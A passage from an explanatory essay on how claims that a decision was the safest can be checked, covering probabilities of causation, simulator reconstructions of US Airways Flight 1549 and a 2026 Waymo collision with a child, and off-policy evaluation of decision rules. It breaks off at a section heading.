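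Dawid and Pearl disagreed most sharply about two questions Dawid had posed. Someone with a headache may ask whether aspirin will help and, once the headache has gone, whether it went because of the aspirin. Most claims that a decision was the safest resemble the second question, since the speaker already knows how things turned out. According to Pearl, Dawid regarded this question as valid and important but untestable. Pearl thought these views irreconcilable, because an answer that matters should affect later decisions, and the success of those decisions tests it. Pearl suggested following people through a series of headaches to see whether those who recovered after taking aspirin once were more likely than average to benefit the next time. This test assumes that people do not change between headaches.

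Pearl's proposal works for headaches because they come back, but nobody could fly Columbia's last mission again with a different decision about the foam. People may also need an answer for reasons unrelated to future decisions about the same person or machine. A family may want to know whether another drug would have saved their father, and a court may have to decide who pays. So Pearl's reply refutes the sceptic's general premise, but it does not make every claim about a single event testable. Working through a case with the best possible data helps show how much we can learn about one person from other people's outcomes.

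### What a perfect trial reveals about one patient

A trial can measure an average effect exactly without showing who benefits. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) describe a trial in which 10 per cent of patients die with a drug and 10 per cent die without it. The trial would give this result whether the drug had no effect on anyone or saved 10 per cent of the patients and killed a different 10 per cent.

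Suppose researchers assign a very large number of patients to option A or option B by coin toss, and everyone follows the assigned treatment. Ten per cent die under A and 20 per cent under B. Suppose also that each patient has a definite outcome under each option. Then there are four kinds of patient, and their percentages depend on one unknown, d, the percentage who would die whichever option they received.

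| Kind of patient | Share of all patients | If d = 0 | If d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would die under either option | d | 0% | 10% |
| Killed by A (would survive B) | 10 − d | 10% | 0% |
| Saved by A (would die under B) | 20 − d | 20% | 10% |
| Would survive either option | 70 + d | 70% | 80% |

Under A, 10 per cent of patients die, and under B, 20 per cent would die. If d per cent would die under either option, then A kills 10 − d per cent, who would have survived under B, and saves 20 − d per cent, who would have died under B. The remaining patients survive either way. No share can be negative, so d must lie between 0 and 10. A therefore saves between 10 and 20 per cent of patients and kills between 0 and 10 per cent. Studying more patients would not reveal d, because that would require seeing the same people under both options.

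The trial does show that A is safer for patients as a group. Whatever d is, the share of patients whom A saves exceeds the share it kills by 10 percentage points, so giving a thousand patients A instead of B prevents 100 deaths on average.

The trial is much less informative about individuals. If a patient took A and died, the chance that B would have saved them is the share killed by A divided by the share who die under A, or (10 − d)/10, which can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Even though the trial has measured both death rates perfectly, it provides no information about whether A was in fact the safest choice for this patient.

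For a patient who took A and survived, the chance that B would have been fatal is (20 − d)/90, which is between about 11 and 22 per cent. The patient would most likely have survived B as well, so a doctor who says that A "saved" this patient is probably wrong, even though A was the better drug to prescribe.

A critic of the other choice has better evidence. If a doctor prescribed B and the patient died, the chance that A would have saved the patient is (20 − d)/20, or at least 50 per cent. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, connect this kind of calculation to lawsuits, where courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles a risk. If the groups being compared are otherwise alike, the chance that a harmed person would have escaped harm without the exposure is at least 1 − 1/R, where R is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without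 it. That chance exceeds one half whenever R exceeds 2. It may also exceed one half when R is below 2, but the trial data can't prove it.

Tian and Pearl also proved that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions. Real disputes usually involve more than two options and several degrees of harm. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) extends the sharp bounds to any number of separate options and outcomes when researchers have both trial data and records of what people chose.

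Less complete data give wider ranges. *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data* (Mueller and Pearl, 2023) considers trials whose researchers report only the difference between two rates because they distrust the separate figures. If we knew only that A lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points, A might save from 10 to 55 per cent of patients and kill from 0 to 45 per cent. Mueller and Pearl's formula gives an upper limit of 100 per cent for the share saved. This is higher than necessary, because A would then also have to kill 90 per cent of patients, and it can't both save and kill the same person.

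### What narrows the range

The simplest way to remove the uncertainty is to assume monotonicity, which here means that A never kills anyone who would have survived B. Then d is 10 and every range shrinks to a single number. B would have saved none of the patients who died under A, and it would have killed 11 per cent of those who survived A. The assumption might be reasonable if A is B plus a harmless vitamin, but not if A is an operation and B is a pill, because some people die in surgery who would have lived without it.

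Measuring more about the patients can also narrow the bounds. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai 2012) calculates the bounds separately for groups of people with the same characteristics and then combines them. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in half. In one half, 20 per cent die under A and nobody dies under B. In the other, nobody dies under A and 40 per cent die under B. The overall death rates are still 10 and 20 per cent, but now d must be 0, because everyone who died under A was in the half where nobody dies under B, so B would have saved them all.

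Another blood test might predict deaths well but be useless for this purpose. It might, for example, divide patients into two halves, one in which 20 per cent die under A and 40 per cent under B, and one in which nobody dies under either. The chance that B would have saved a patient who died under A could still be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

The most surprising information Tian and Pearl use comes from records of people who chose their own treatment. People who choose a treatment may differ from those who avoid it, and that difference is useful here, although it normally makes statisticians distrust such records. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who had chosen to take a drug that relieves a symptom. In a trial, 16 in every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 in every 1,000 who did not get it. The manufacturer argues that this is only a minor increase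 in risk.

The plaintiff brings a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and half of them took it. Among the users 2 in 1,000 died, and among the non-users 28 in 1,000. Because non-users were half the population, the non-users who died made up 14 in 1,000 of everyone surveyed. In the trial, the same proportion of people died without the drug. So everyone who would have died without the drug was a non-user, and every user would have survived without it. The probability that the drug killed Mr A is therefore 100 per cent.

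This shows that data about other people can sometimes settle what would have happened to one person. But a small change in the data can undo such a result, and Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers. If the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the chance that the drug killed Mr A could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, because the additional 1 in 1,000 who would die without the drug might or might not be the same people as the users who died.

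The method also assumes that people respond to a drug the same way whether they choose it or a researcher assigns it, and that the trial and the survey describe the same population. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the first assumption, since taking part in a study can create fears and expectations that affect the result. The second can fail because trials tend to recruit patients by strict health criteria. With real data, either problem could easily produce a difference of one death per thousand between a trial and a survey.

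### Does a decision-maker need to know who was harmed?

Mueller and Pearl want doctors to use these calculations before they prescribe. In their main example, a trial finds that 49 per cent of patients survive with a drug and 21 per cent without it, with almost identical results for men and women. A survey then finds that 70 per cent of each sex choose the drug. Among men, 70 per cent survive whether or not they take it. Among women, 27 per cent of those who take it survive, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't.

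Seventy per cent of men survive when they choose for themselves whether to take the drug, more than would survive if all of them took it or if none did, so some men must be avoiding a drug that would kill them. In the full calculation, the drug saves 49 per cent of men and kills 21 per cent, while it saves 28 per cent of women and kills none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should not hesitate to take the drug, but that a man has a serious risk to consider.

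Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called this approach "dangerously misguided" and defended traditional decision theory. Under that theory, a man who wants to live takes the drug, as a woman does, because his chance of survival is 49 per cent with it and 21 per cent without it. Learning that the drug would kill some men who would otherwise live does not change either number. It would change his decision only if he could find out whether he was one of them.

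The split can matter to someone who thinks it worse to kill a patient than to fail to save one. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) discusses a rule that multiplies the probability of harm by a number expressing this aversion and subtracts the result from the average benefit. In the trial of A and B, the average benefit of A is 10 percentage points. With an aversion of 2, A is justified if it kills at most 5 per cent of patients. The trial results are consistent with any figure from 0 to 10 per cent, so they don't settle whether A is justified. The same paper shows that a weaker assumption related to monotonicity can settle a decision of this kind when the bounds alone can't.

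A doctor who follows the rule may choose B even though twice as many patients die under B as under A. That seems hard to justify to the patients, but it is coherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) derives such preferences from a consistent set of axioms and argues that statisticians should not dictate what decision-makers value. Consistency does not make the preference easier to apply, because the doctor still has to estimate how many people A kills. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that people who accept counterfactuals and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

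The information needed to check a safety claim therefore depends on the harm measure. If the measure counts every death equally, the death rates under A and B are enough to compare them as rules. If it gives extra weight to deaths that the chosen option caused, the checker also needs to know how many of the people who died would have lived under the other option.

### Is there a definite outcome to know?

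The table of four kinds of patient is based on the assumption that each patient would definitely live or definitely die under each option. Pearl reports that Dawid called this assumption "fatalistic". Pearl answered that a person's fate looks less mysterious once it depends on everything that might affect the reaction, including events after the treatment. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces the whole dispute to Pearl's claim, which Dawid rejects, that any probabilistic model can be made deterministic by adding unobserved variables.

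If the world really is chancy, the sceptic has a stronger argument. Alan Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* argues for the claim in its title, and a 2007 blog post with the same title sets out the reasoning in two steps. First, if something might not have happened, it is false that it would have happened. Second, any chance that it would fail to happen, however small, means that it might not have happened. Almost every interesting statement about what would have happened leaves some such chance, so almost all of them are false.

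The manager's strong claim is that someone would have been hurt if the plant had stopped. On Hájek's argument, this is false because there was some chance of an uneventful restart. By the same argument, it is false that nobody would have been hurt, because there was also some chance of an injury. So neither the manager nor the inspector can be right about what would have happened. This conclusion is stronger than premise 2, which is only that nobody observes the answer.

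Few philosophers accept this conclusion, though Boylan, in *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, calls the sceptics' argument simple and powerful. Boylan says their opponents mostly try to explain how chancy counterfactuals could be true. Someone making a safety claim can avoid the problem by including the chance. "If the plant had stopped, there would have been a 6 in 1,000 chance of an injury" can be true even though there might have been no injury. Hajek (2025) also favours an account of counterfactuals based on chances, in place of the usual one based on the possible worlds most similar to ours.

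Some statisticians have made a similar change. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) reviews models in which a potential outcome is a range of possible results with probabilities, so a question about what would have happened may not have a single answer. Beckers proposes a version as a compromise between Pearl and Dawid, and credits Dawid with suggesting the underlying idea.

Knowing each patient's chance of dying under A and under B doesn't by itself reveal what would have happened to one patient. Suppose every patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying under A and a 20 per cent chance under B, and that the two results are independent. Then a patient who died under A would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving under B. That figure depends on the assumption of independence, and the trial results alone are compatible with any figure from 0 to 100 per cent. For example, the same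 results would appear if every patient's fate were fixed in advance and B would have saved none of the patients who died under A.

The sceptic's conclusion is therefore too broad. In the trial of A and B, the data show that giving A is safer than giving B, since the death rates are 10 and 20 per cent. They only put bounds on the probability that A was safer for a particular patient, and for a patient who died the bounds exclude nothing. The same difference applies to the plant manager's decision. A large enough experiment could show whether plants with vibrating pumps have fewer injuries when they keep running, and under stronger assumptions records of past decisions might show it too. Neither would establish that stopping this plant on this Monday would have hurt someone. That would take evidence about this plant, such as a simulation of its restart.

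## Rebuilding the rejected option in a simulator

To estimate what would have happened if the plant had stopped on Monday, an engineer could build a computer model of the plant and run the restart in it. The result would be a prediction, not an observation, much like Pearl's figure of 15 volts at a current nobody used. How far anyone should trust it depends mainly on four conditions:

- Known laws govern the outcome. Engineers can calculate how fast a steel vessel cools, but not whether a tired operator will open the wrong valve.
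- Someone recorded the starting conditions. If the engineer has to guess Monday's temperatures and pressures, the answer is a guess too.
- The model has correctly predicted cases with known results, preferably cases its builders did not use to adjust it.
- The branch point is defensible. The simulated operators should start to act differently at a moment when the real ones could have done so, knowing only what they knew then.

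A model can meet some of these conditions and fail others. NASA's engineers knew how much absorbent Columbia carried, but could not calculate how long a patch of ice and metal would have protected the wing. Models of machines also tend to be more accurate than models of people. The vehicles were fairly easy to model in the cases of an airliner that lost its engines over New York in 2009 and a robotaxi that struck a child in California in 2026. Most of the doubt was about how quickly a person would have reacted and when the imagined alternative should begin.

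### Flight 1549 and the runways within reach

On 15 January 2009 a US Airways Airbus A320 took off from LaGuardia airport in New York with 155 people on board. About a minute and a half later it hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. Everyone survived, though five people were seriously injured.

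The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), concluded that ditching, rather than trying to land at an airport, gave "the highest probability that the accident would be survivable". This claim is well specified because it names the rejected option (an airport landing) and the harm measure (survival), and the word "probability" makes it a claim about risk rather than about what would have happened.

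The investigators tested the rejected option in April 2009, in Airbus simulators in Toulouse. Data from the aircraft's recorders and the airport radar let them reproduce the flight's position, speed, height and weight, as well as the wind. Pilots tried to glide to one of two LaGuardia runways or to Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey. They made 20 attempts from a point just before the engines failed, and the investigators discarded 5 for poor data or simulator faults. In the other 15, the pilots turned for the runway as soon as the engines failed. The investigators also reported one attempt in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning.

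| Runway | When the pilot turned | Usable runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 22 | Immediately | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia 13 | Immediately | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro 19 | Immediately | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia 13 | After 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

With an immediate turn, 8 of 15 attempts (53 per cent) succeeded. But no real crew could have turned immediately, because the pilots first had to realize how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do. The 35-second delay allowed for this, and it does not seem too long. On the cockpit recording, the captain calls for the emergency checklist about 17 seconds after the birds struck, and the first officer then spends 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines. The captain told controllers that the aircraft might end up in the Hudson a full minute after the strike.

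The answer therefore depends on when the simulated alternative begins. If it begins at the moment of the strike, an airport landing was about as likely as not, but if it begins when the crew could have understood their situation, the only simulated attempt failed.

One attempt can't establish a probability, however. A delayed attempt was certain to fail if the runway was out of reach, but it would also fail half the time if the odds were even. The investigators could have learned much more by repeating the run, and by trying delays of 10, 20 and 30 seconds to find when the runway became unreachable.

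A delayed turn should succeed less often than an immediate one, so the results of the immediate turns put a rough ceiling on its chances. An aircraft without thrust can exchange speed for height, but it can't recover the energy it loses to drag, so a pilot who turns later has less energy left to reach a runway. Flight 1549 reached its highest point, about 3,060 feet, some 20 seconds after the strike. Forty seconds later it was at 1,650 feet.

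The ceiling is imprecise. With only 15 runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate extends from about 27 to 79 per cent. The five discarded runs add some doubt, since including them would have put the rate anywhere from 40 per cent, if all had failed, to 65 per cent, if all had succeeded. But the conditions favoured the pilots. The investigators had briefed them fully on the manoeuvre, so they knew that the engines would fail and where they were going to turn. The NTSB made a similar point about the ditching trials, whose pilots also knew that a mistake would not kill them.

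Even a 53 per cent chance of reaching a runway would not have made the attempt a good idea, because an aircraft that fell short of LaGuardia would have come down in a city. The captain told investigators that turning back "would have been an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options", and the NTSB added that a direct return meant crossing Manhattan and endangering people on the ground.

Let *p* be the chance of reaching the runway, *s* the chance that a crash short of it would be survivable, and *q* the chance that ditching would be. Turning back offers the better odds only if

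*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s* > *q*

The NTSB gave no figures for *s* or *q*. Suppose that *s* is 10 per cent. With an immediate turn, *p* is about 53 per cent and the left side is about 58 per cent, so ditching is the better choice if *q* is higher than that. If the delay reduces *p* to 20 per cent, *q* needs to exceed only 28 per cent. At the top of the confidence interval, where *p* is 79 per cent, *q* would need to exceed 81 per cent. The formula leaves out people on the ground, and counting them would strengthen the case for ditching.

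The finding therefore depends heavily on how survivable the ditching was, and the good outcome alone is poor evidence of that. The NTSB attributed the success mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances". Visibility was good, the water was calm and the crew was very experienced. Ferries were close by, and the first reached the aircraft within about four minutes. The aircraft also happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, which the rules did not require on this route. According to the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings*, about 64 people used its forward slide-rafts. A captain could see the daylight, the calm water and the boats from the air, so these should count towards the probability of survival that day, though not towards the chances of surviving a ditching in general.

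The simulator trials of the ditching itself seem at first to count against the captain's choice. When European and US authorities certify that an airliner can survive landing on water, they assume it will touch down in a certain way. For the A320, the target was a descent angle of half a degree. Pilots made 14 simulated ditchings, 2 of which gave poor data. In 11 of the other 12, the aircraft descended more steeply, at 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. The exception was flown by an Airbus test pilot, who kept the aircraft fast and level just above the water until it settled. The NTSB concluded that pilots without engine power are unlikely to meet all of the certification targets.

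But the real aircraft came down at 3.4 degrees, and everyone got out even though the impact broke open the rear fuselage and let water in. None of the simulated ditchings was more than 0.2 degrees steeper. Speed and a dipped wing also affect whether an aircraft breaks up, but the trials suggest that this crew did not need an exceptionally good touchdown for the passengers to live. That makes a high value of *q* easier to believe.

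In the first set of trials, pilots made normal landings at LaGuardia, and all succeeded. This showed that the pilots and equipment could manage an ordinary approach, but not that the simulators accurately reproduced a long glide with two wrecked engines. The real flight allowed a closer test because its result was known. Airbus simulated the last 300 feet and found that the aircraft had behaved as designed. The real ditching angle also fell within the range of the simulated ones.

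This is good support for the claim that ditching was the safest option given the evidence the crew had. The support comes more from the physics of gliding and the consequences of falling short than from the failed run. It doesn't show that ditching was actually the safest option. Five people were seriously hurt on the river, and the aircraft landed on a runway in eight simulator runs. A crew that had somehow known at once that the engines wouldn't recover might have brought everyone back uninjured.

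### A child in Santa Monica and a modelled driver

In a traffic collision, the rejected option can be a different driver. On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 am, a driverless car operated by the robotaxi company Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo said that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

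The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that no such driver exists, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road. The model has two parts, one for when the driver reacts and one for what the driver does.

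The timing part has to decide when to start the clock. In a laboratory, a researcher can measure the time from a flash of light to the press of a pedal, but events in traffic often develop gradually. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, by Engström, Liu and colleagues, proposes a method based on surprise. As *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains it, the clock starts when the driver first gets evidence that contradicts their expectations, and the driver responds once enough of this evidence has built up. Waymo's researchers call the time from the start of the surprising event to its end the ramp-up time. They fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

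response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The modelled driver responds faster to a child who darts out than to a car that drifts slowly into the lane, because the ramp-up is shorter. Changing the intercept makes the driver quicker or slower, much like choosing a different percentile of the population. Waymo chose a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, which sets a stricter standard for its software.

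The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) says that once the modelled driver responds, the braking force increases at a constant rate until it reaches a maximum. Waymo's simulation also models swerving left and swerving right. It uses whichever of the three responses turned out best as the human's result, although a real driver would have to choose one without knowing how each would turn out.

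The result is sensitive to when the modelled human brakes, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The robotaxi then takes about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the modelled human takes about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human must therefore have started braking about 2 metres, or roughly a quarter of a second, later than the robotaxi. A human who braked a quarter of a second sooner would have done as well as the robotaxi, and one who braked 0.15 seconds later would have hit the child at the full 17 mph.

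Waymo's post gives 14 mph as a single figure, without a range or the response time used to calculate it. Real attentive drivers' response times differ by more than a quarter of a second, so a range would have been more informative. Kusano and colleagues say that applying the model to some scenarios requires expert judgement. To check the figure, an outsider would need to know which judgements Waymo's staff made in this case.

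The published evidence for the model includes response times from human data and Waymo's checks of its simulator, which compare simulated results with what the same software does on a test track. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) ran both the robotaxi's software and the human model through 16 conflicts reconstructed from ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced serious injury risk by 93 per cent, while the human model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84 per cent.

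These results show that the modelled human is a demanding benchmark, since it would have prevented most of a set of fatal crashes, but not that it brakes when real attentive drivers would. Researchers can test this by running a model on near misses, where they already know what a human did.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, did this for two other models, which a United Nations regulation uses to represent a "competent and careful" driver. They took 38 recorded incidents in which a car cut in sharply and the driver behind braked in time. For each model, they removed the driver's braking and kept the driver's car at a constant speed until the model applied the brakes. One model generally reacted later than the humans and crashed in three incidents. The other generally braked much earlier than the humans.

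Both models were already in the regulation, but neither behaved like the drivers it was meant to represent. Waymo's model was not part of the study and may do better. The study shows why a model needs more than a plausible description and sensible-looking parameters. Its sample contained only incidents that humans had escaped, so it can show that a model crashes too often but not that it avoids too many crashes. Showing that would require cases in which attentive humans crashed.

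### Which moment should the comparison start from?

Even a perfect model of human reactions would leave out much of what people wanted to know about the collision. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict, by staying out of a dangerous situation, and avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun. Their human model covers only the second. It "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the vehicle under evaluation, so in Santa Monica the simulated human was already driving down the same street at 17 mph when the child appeared.

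This is a sensible way to isolate reaction and braking, but the comparison therefore can't show whether 17 mph was too fast. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, raised this objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human*, arguing that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so would not have needed a panic stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, is also looking at the earlier period. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, NHTSA said it would examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children, as well as its adherence to posted speed limits.

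Waymo's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much the earlier speed mattered. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The robotaxi's braking reduced the square by at least 17² − 6² = 253, and the modelled human's reduced it by 17² − 14² = 93. Subtracting each amount from the square of a lower starting speed gives the square of the speed at impact.

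| Speed when the child appeared | Impact speed with the robotaxi's braking | Impact speed with the modelled human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops before contact | 11 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops before contact | 9 mph |
| 11 mph | Stops before contact | 5 mph |

If the robotaxi had been travelling at 15 mph, it would have stopped just short of the child. A human driver with the slower reactions assumed in Waymo's model, but travelling at 11 mph, would have hit her at about the same speed as the robotaxi did. These figures assume that the car and the child would have been in the same places as in the actual crash when she appeared. They slightly overstate the impact speeds, because a slower car covers less ground before braking.

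A starting speed of 15 mph has a basis in the speed limit just before the crash site. The latest account from the federal investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, infers that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash. That may be right, but the car could also have left the slower zone at 15 mph and gained 2 mph in the next second. The car's logs would show which happened, but the NTSB has not published its speed inside the slower zone.

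The NTSB's account also differs from NHTSA's on what a careful driver would have seen. According to NHTSA's notice, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the school and from the car, found that she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed between that vehicle and the stopped Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Cars lined up outside a school at half past eight are a fairly strong sign that children may step out from between them.

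In its preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, the NTSB gives no probable cause and says that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation. According to Newton's article, the NTSB concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, but the account contains no such judgement. The recall query that NHTSA opened in November 2026, reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), is not a verdict on the crash either, because it concerns school buses.

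If the 14 mph figure is exactly right, it supports the claim that the robotaxi's emergency response was better than that of an attentive human starting from the same position. Waymo claimed roughly this, and did not say that the car had taken the safest action available. To check that stronger claim, we would have to compare the car's action with its other options, which included driving more slowly, keeping farther from the queue and leaving the school by another street. A comparison with a human who was also doing 17 mph doesn't show whether any of these would have been safer. Waymo's testing programme requires the software to do at least as well as the human model across groups of scenarios, and is not meant to show that an action was the best possible. Kusano and colleagues say that beating the model in every variation would not be feasible.

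If the comparison starts at an earlier branch point, as some critics want, the investigator has to say how a careful human would have driven along that street, and some humans would have been going faster than 17 mph. Different driving would also have changed where the robotaxi was when the child stepped out. If the robotaxi had driven at 15 mph for the previous five seconds, it would have been about 4.5 metres farther back when the child stepped out, and she might have crossed safely in front of it. But if it had left the stop sign two seconds sooner and driven at the same speed, it would have passed before she reached the road.

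In that sense, hurrying away from the school would have turned out safer, though nobody would recommend it to drivers. The earlier the branch point, the more the simulated outcome depends on such coincidences, and the less reliably it shows whether the driving was careful. A reconstruction of one morning also cannot establish how many children each speed would injure over thousands of mornings, which someone choosing a speed for robotaxis near schools needs to know.

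## Judging a rule over many decisions

A company that runs robotaxis has to choose a speed for every school street its cars use, and plant managers often deal with vibrating pumps. When similar decisions recur, people can ask how much harm would follow if everyone in that situation followed a certain rule, such as "keep the pump running if the vibration is mild and stop it if it is severe". Records can help answer this, because one manager has often chosen the option that another rejected.

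Judging a rule does not settle what would have happened in a single case, and even perfect data may leave wide bounds on that. The judgment also depends on which rule the decision is supposed to represent. A manager who kept a pump running may have followed the rule "always run on", "run on if the planned stop is less than five weeks away", or "run on without reading the oil test, even though a bad result would be a reason to stop". These rules may have very different safety records, so the manager should have to name the rule before seeing the results.

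### Estimating one rule from another rule's records

The most direct way to test a rule is to follow it in some randomly chosen cases and count the injuries. If the rule might be dangerous, people would rather evaluate it using past decisions made under a different rule. Computer scientists call this off-policy evaluation, where a "policy" is a decision rule.

Suppose a company uses a lottery to decide whether its managers keep a vibrating pump running. The probability of keeping it running is 0.8 if the vibration is mild and 0.2 if it is severe. The company logs ten decisions and the number of minor injuries that followed each one.

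| Decision | Vibration | Action | Probability of that action | Weight | Minor injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild | Ran on | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Mild | Ran on | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | Mild | Ran on | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 4 | Mild | Ran on | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 5 | Mild | Stopped | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | Severe | Ran on | 0.2 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | Severe | Stopped | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 8 | Severe | Stopped | 0.8 | 1.25 | 3 |
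| 9 | Severe | Stopped | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 10 | Severe | Stopped | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2 |

Keeping the pump running led to 1.6 injuries per decision, against 2.0 for stopping it, but the comparison is unfair because four of the five pumps that kept running had only mild vibration.

The standard correction is to weight each outcome by one over the probability of the action taken. When the vibration is severe, the lottery keeps only one pump in five running, so the one such case in the log has to stand in for five. To estimate the harm from a new rule, an analyst keeps the decisions that agree with the rule, multiplies each outcome by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the number of decisions in the whole log:

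estimated harm = (1/*n*) × Σ (*mᵢ* × *yᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of logged decisions, *yᵢ* is the harm that followed decision *i*, and *pᵢ* is the probability that the old rule assigned to the action taken. The term *mᵢ* is 1 if the new rule would have chosen the same action and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Calculation | Estimated injuries per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Always run on | (1.25 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 10 | 3.25 |
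| Always stop | (5 × 2 + 1.25 × 8) / 10 | 2.0 |
| Run on if mild, stop if severe | (1.25 × 2 + 1.25 × 8) / 10 | 1.25 |

The rule of always running on now looks like the worst of the three. The mixed rule, which no one had followed consistently, is the best. It also does better than the lottery, which led to 1.8 injuries per decision.

The method needs overlap, meaning that the old rule must sometimes have chosen each action the new rule would choose in similar circumstances. Suppose the company had never kept a severely vibrating pump running. Decision 6 would then also have been a stop, with, say, 2 injuries, and all five stops for severe vibration would have a probability and a weight of 1. The estimate for the mixed rule would still be 1.25. For "always run on", only the first four decisions would match, and an analyst who applied the formula anyway would get 0.25 injuries per decision.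 The most dangerous rule would look like the safest because the log would no longer contain the cases in which it does harm.

The correct figure is 0.25 + *h*/2, where *h* is the average number of injuries from running a severely vibrating pump. The log would be the same whether *h* were 0 or 20, so we can't use it to work out the harm from always keeping the pump running.

### Missing reasons and shrinking samples

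Real managers seldom decide by lottery, so analysts usually have to estimate the probabilities from the recorded circumstances. This goes wrong if the managers also acted on something they did not record. Suppose 1,000 plants log a mild vibration, and at 200 of them the pump also makes a grinding noise that nobody writes down. Managers who hear the noise stop the pump, and the others keep it running. Whatever the managers do, the plants with grinding pumps have 3 minor injuries each and the others have 0.5.

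Managers stopped a fifth of all mildly vibrating pumps in the log, so there seems to be plenty of overlap. The formula gives 3 injuries per decision for always stopping and 0.5 for always running on, but the true figure for both rules is 1. More records would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error. Statisticians call the noise a hidden confounder, because it affects both the decision and the outcome. In medicine, the usual confounder is how ill the patient is. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that statistics alone can't verify that a database includes every confounder. Someone who knows how doctors decide has to judge whether anything important is missing.

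Even without hidden confounders, a few records can dominate the estimate. In the table of ten decisions, decision 6 accounts for 3.0 of the 3.25 injuries estimated for always running on. If it had led to one injury instead of six, the estimate would have been 0.75, and always running on would have looked like the best rule. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For always running on it is 100/31.25, so the five matching decisions are equivalent to only about 3.2 equally weighted ones. The mixed rule has eight matching decisions with equal weights, so its effective sample size is 8.

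The problem gets much worse when a rule makes a series of decisions about the same person, because the weight of the whole record is the product of the weights at each step. If doctors had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing with a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, only about 1 per cent of 13-step records would match it throughout. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after strokes, reports a largest weight of almost a quadrillion and an effective sample size of 93.6 for a rule evaluated on 44,894 patients. That is 0.21 per cent of the patients, while a common rule of thumb sets the minimum at 10 per cent.

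### The AI Clinician

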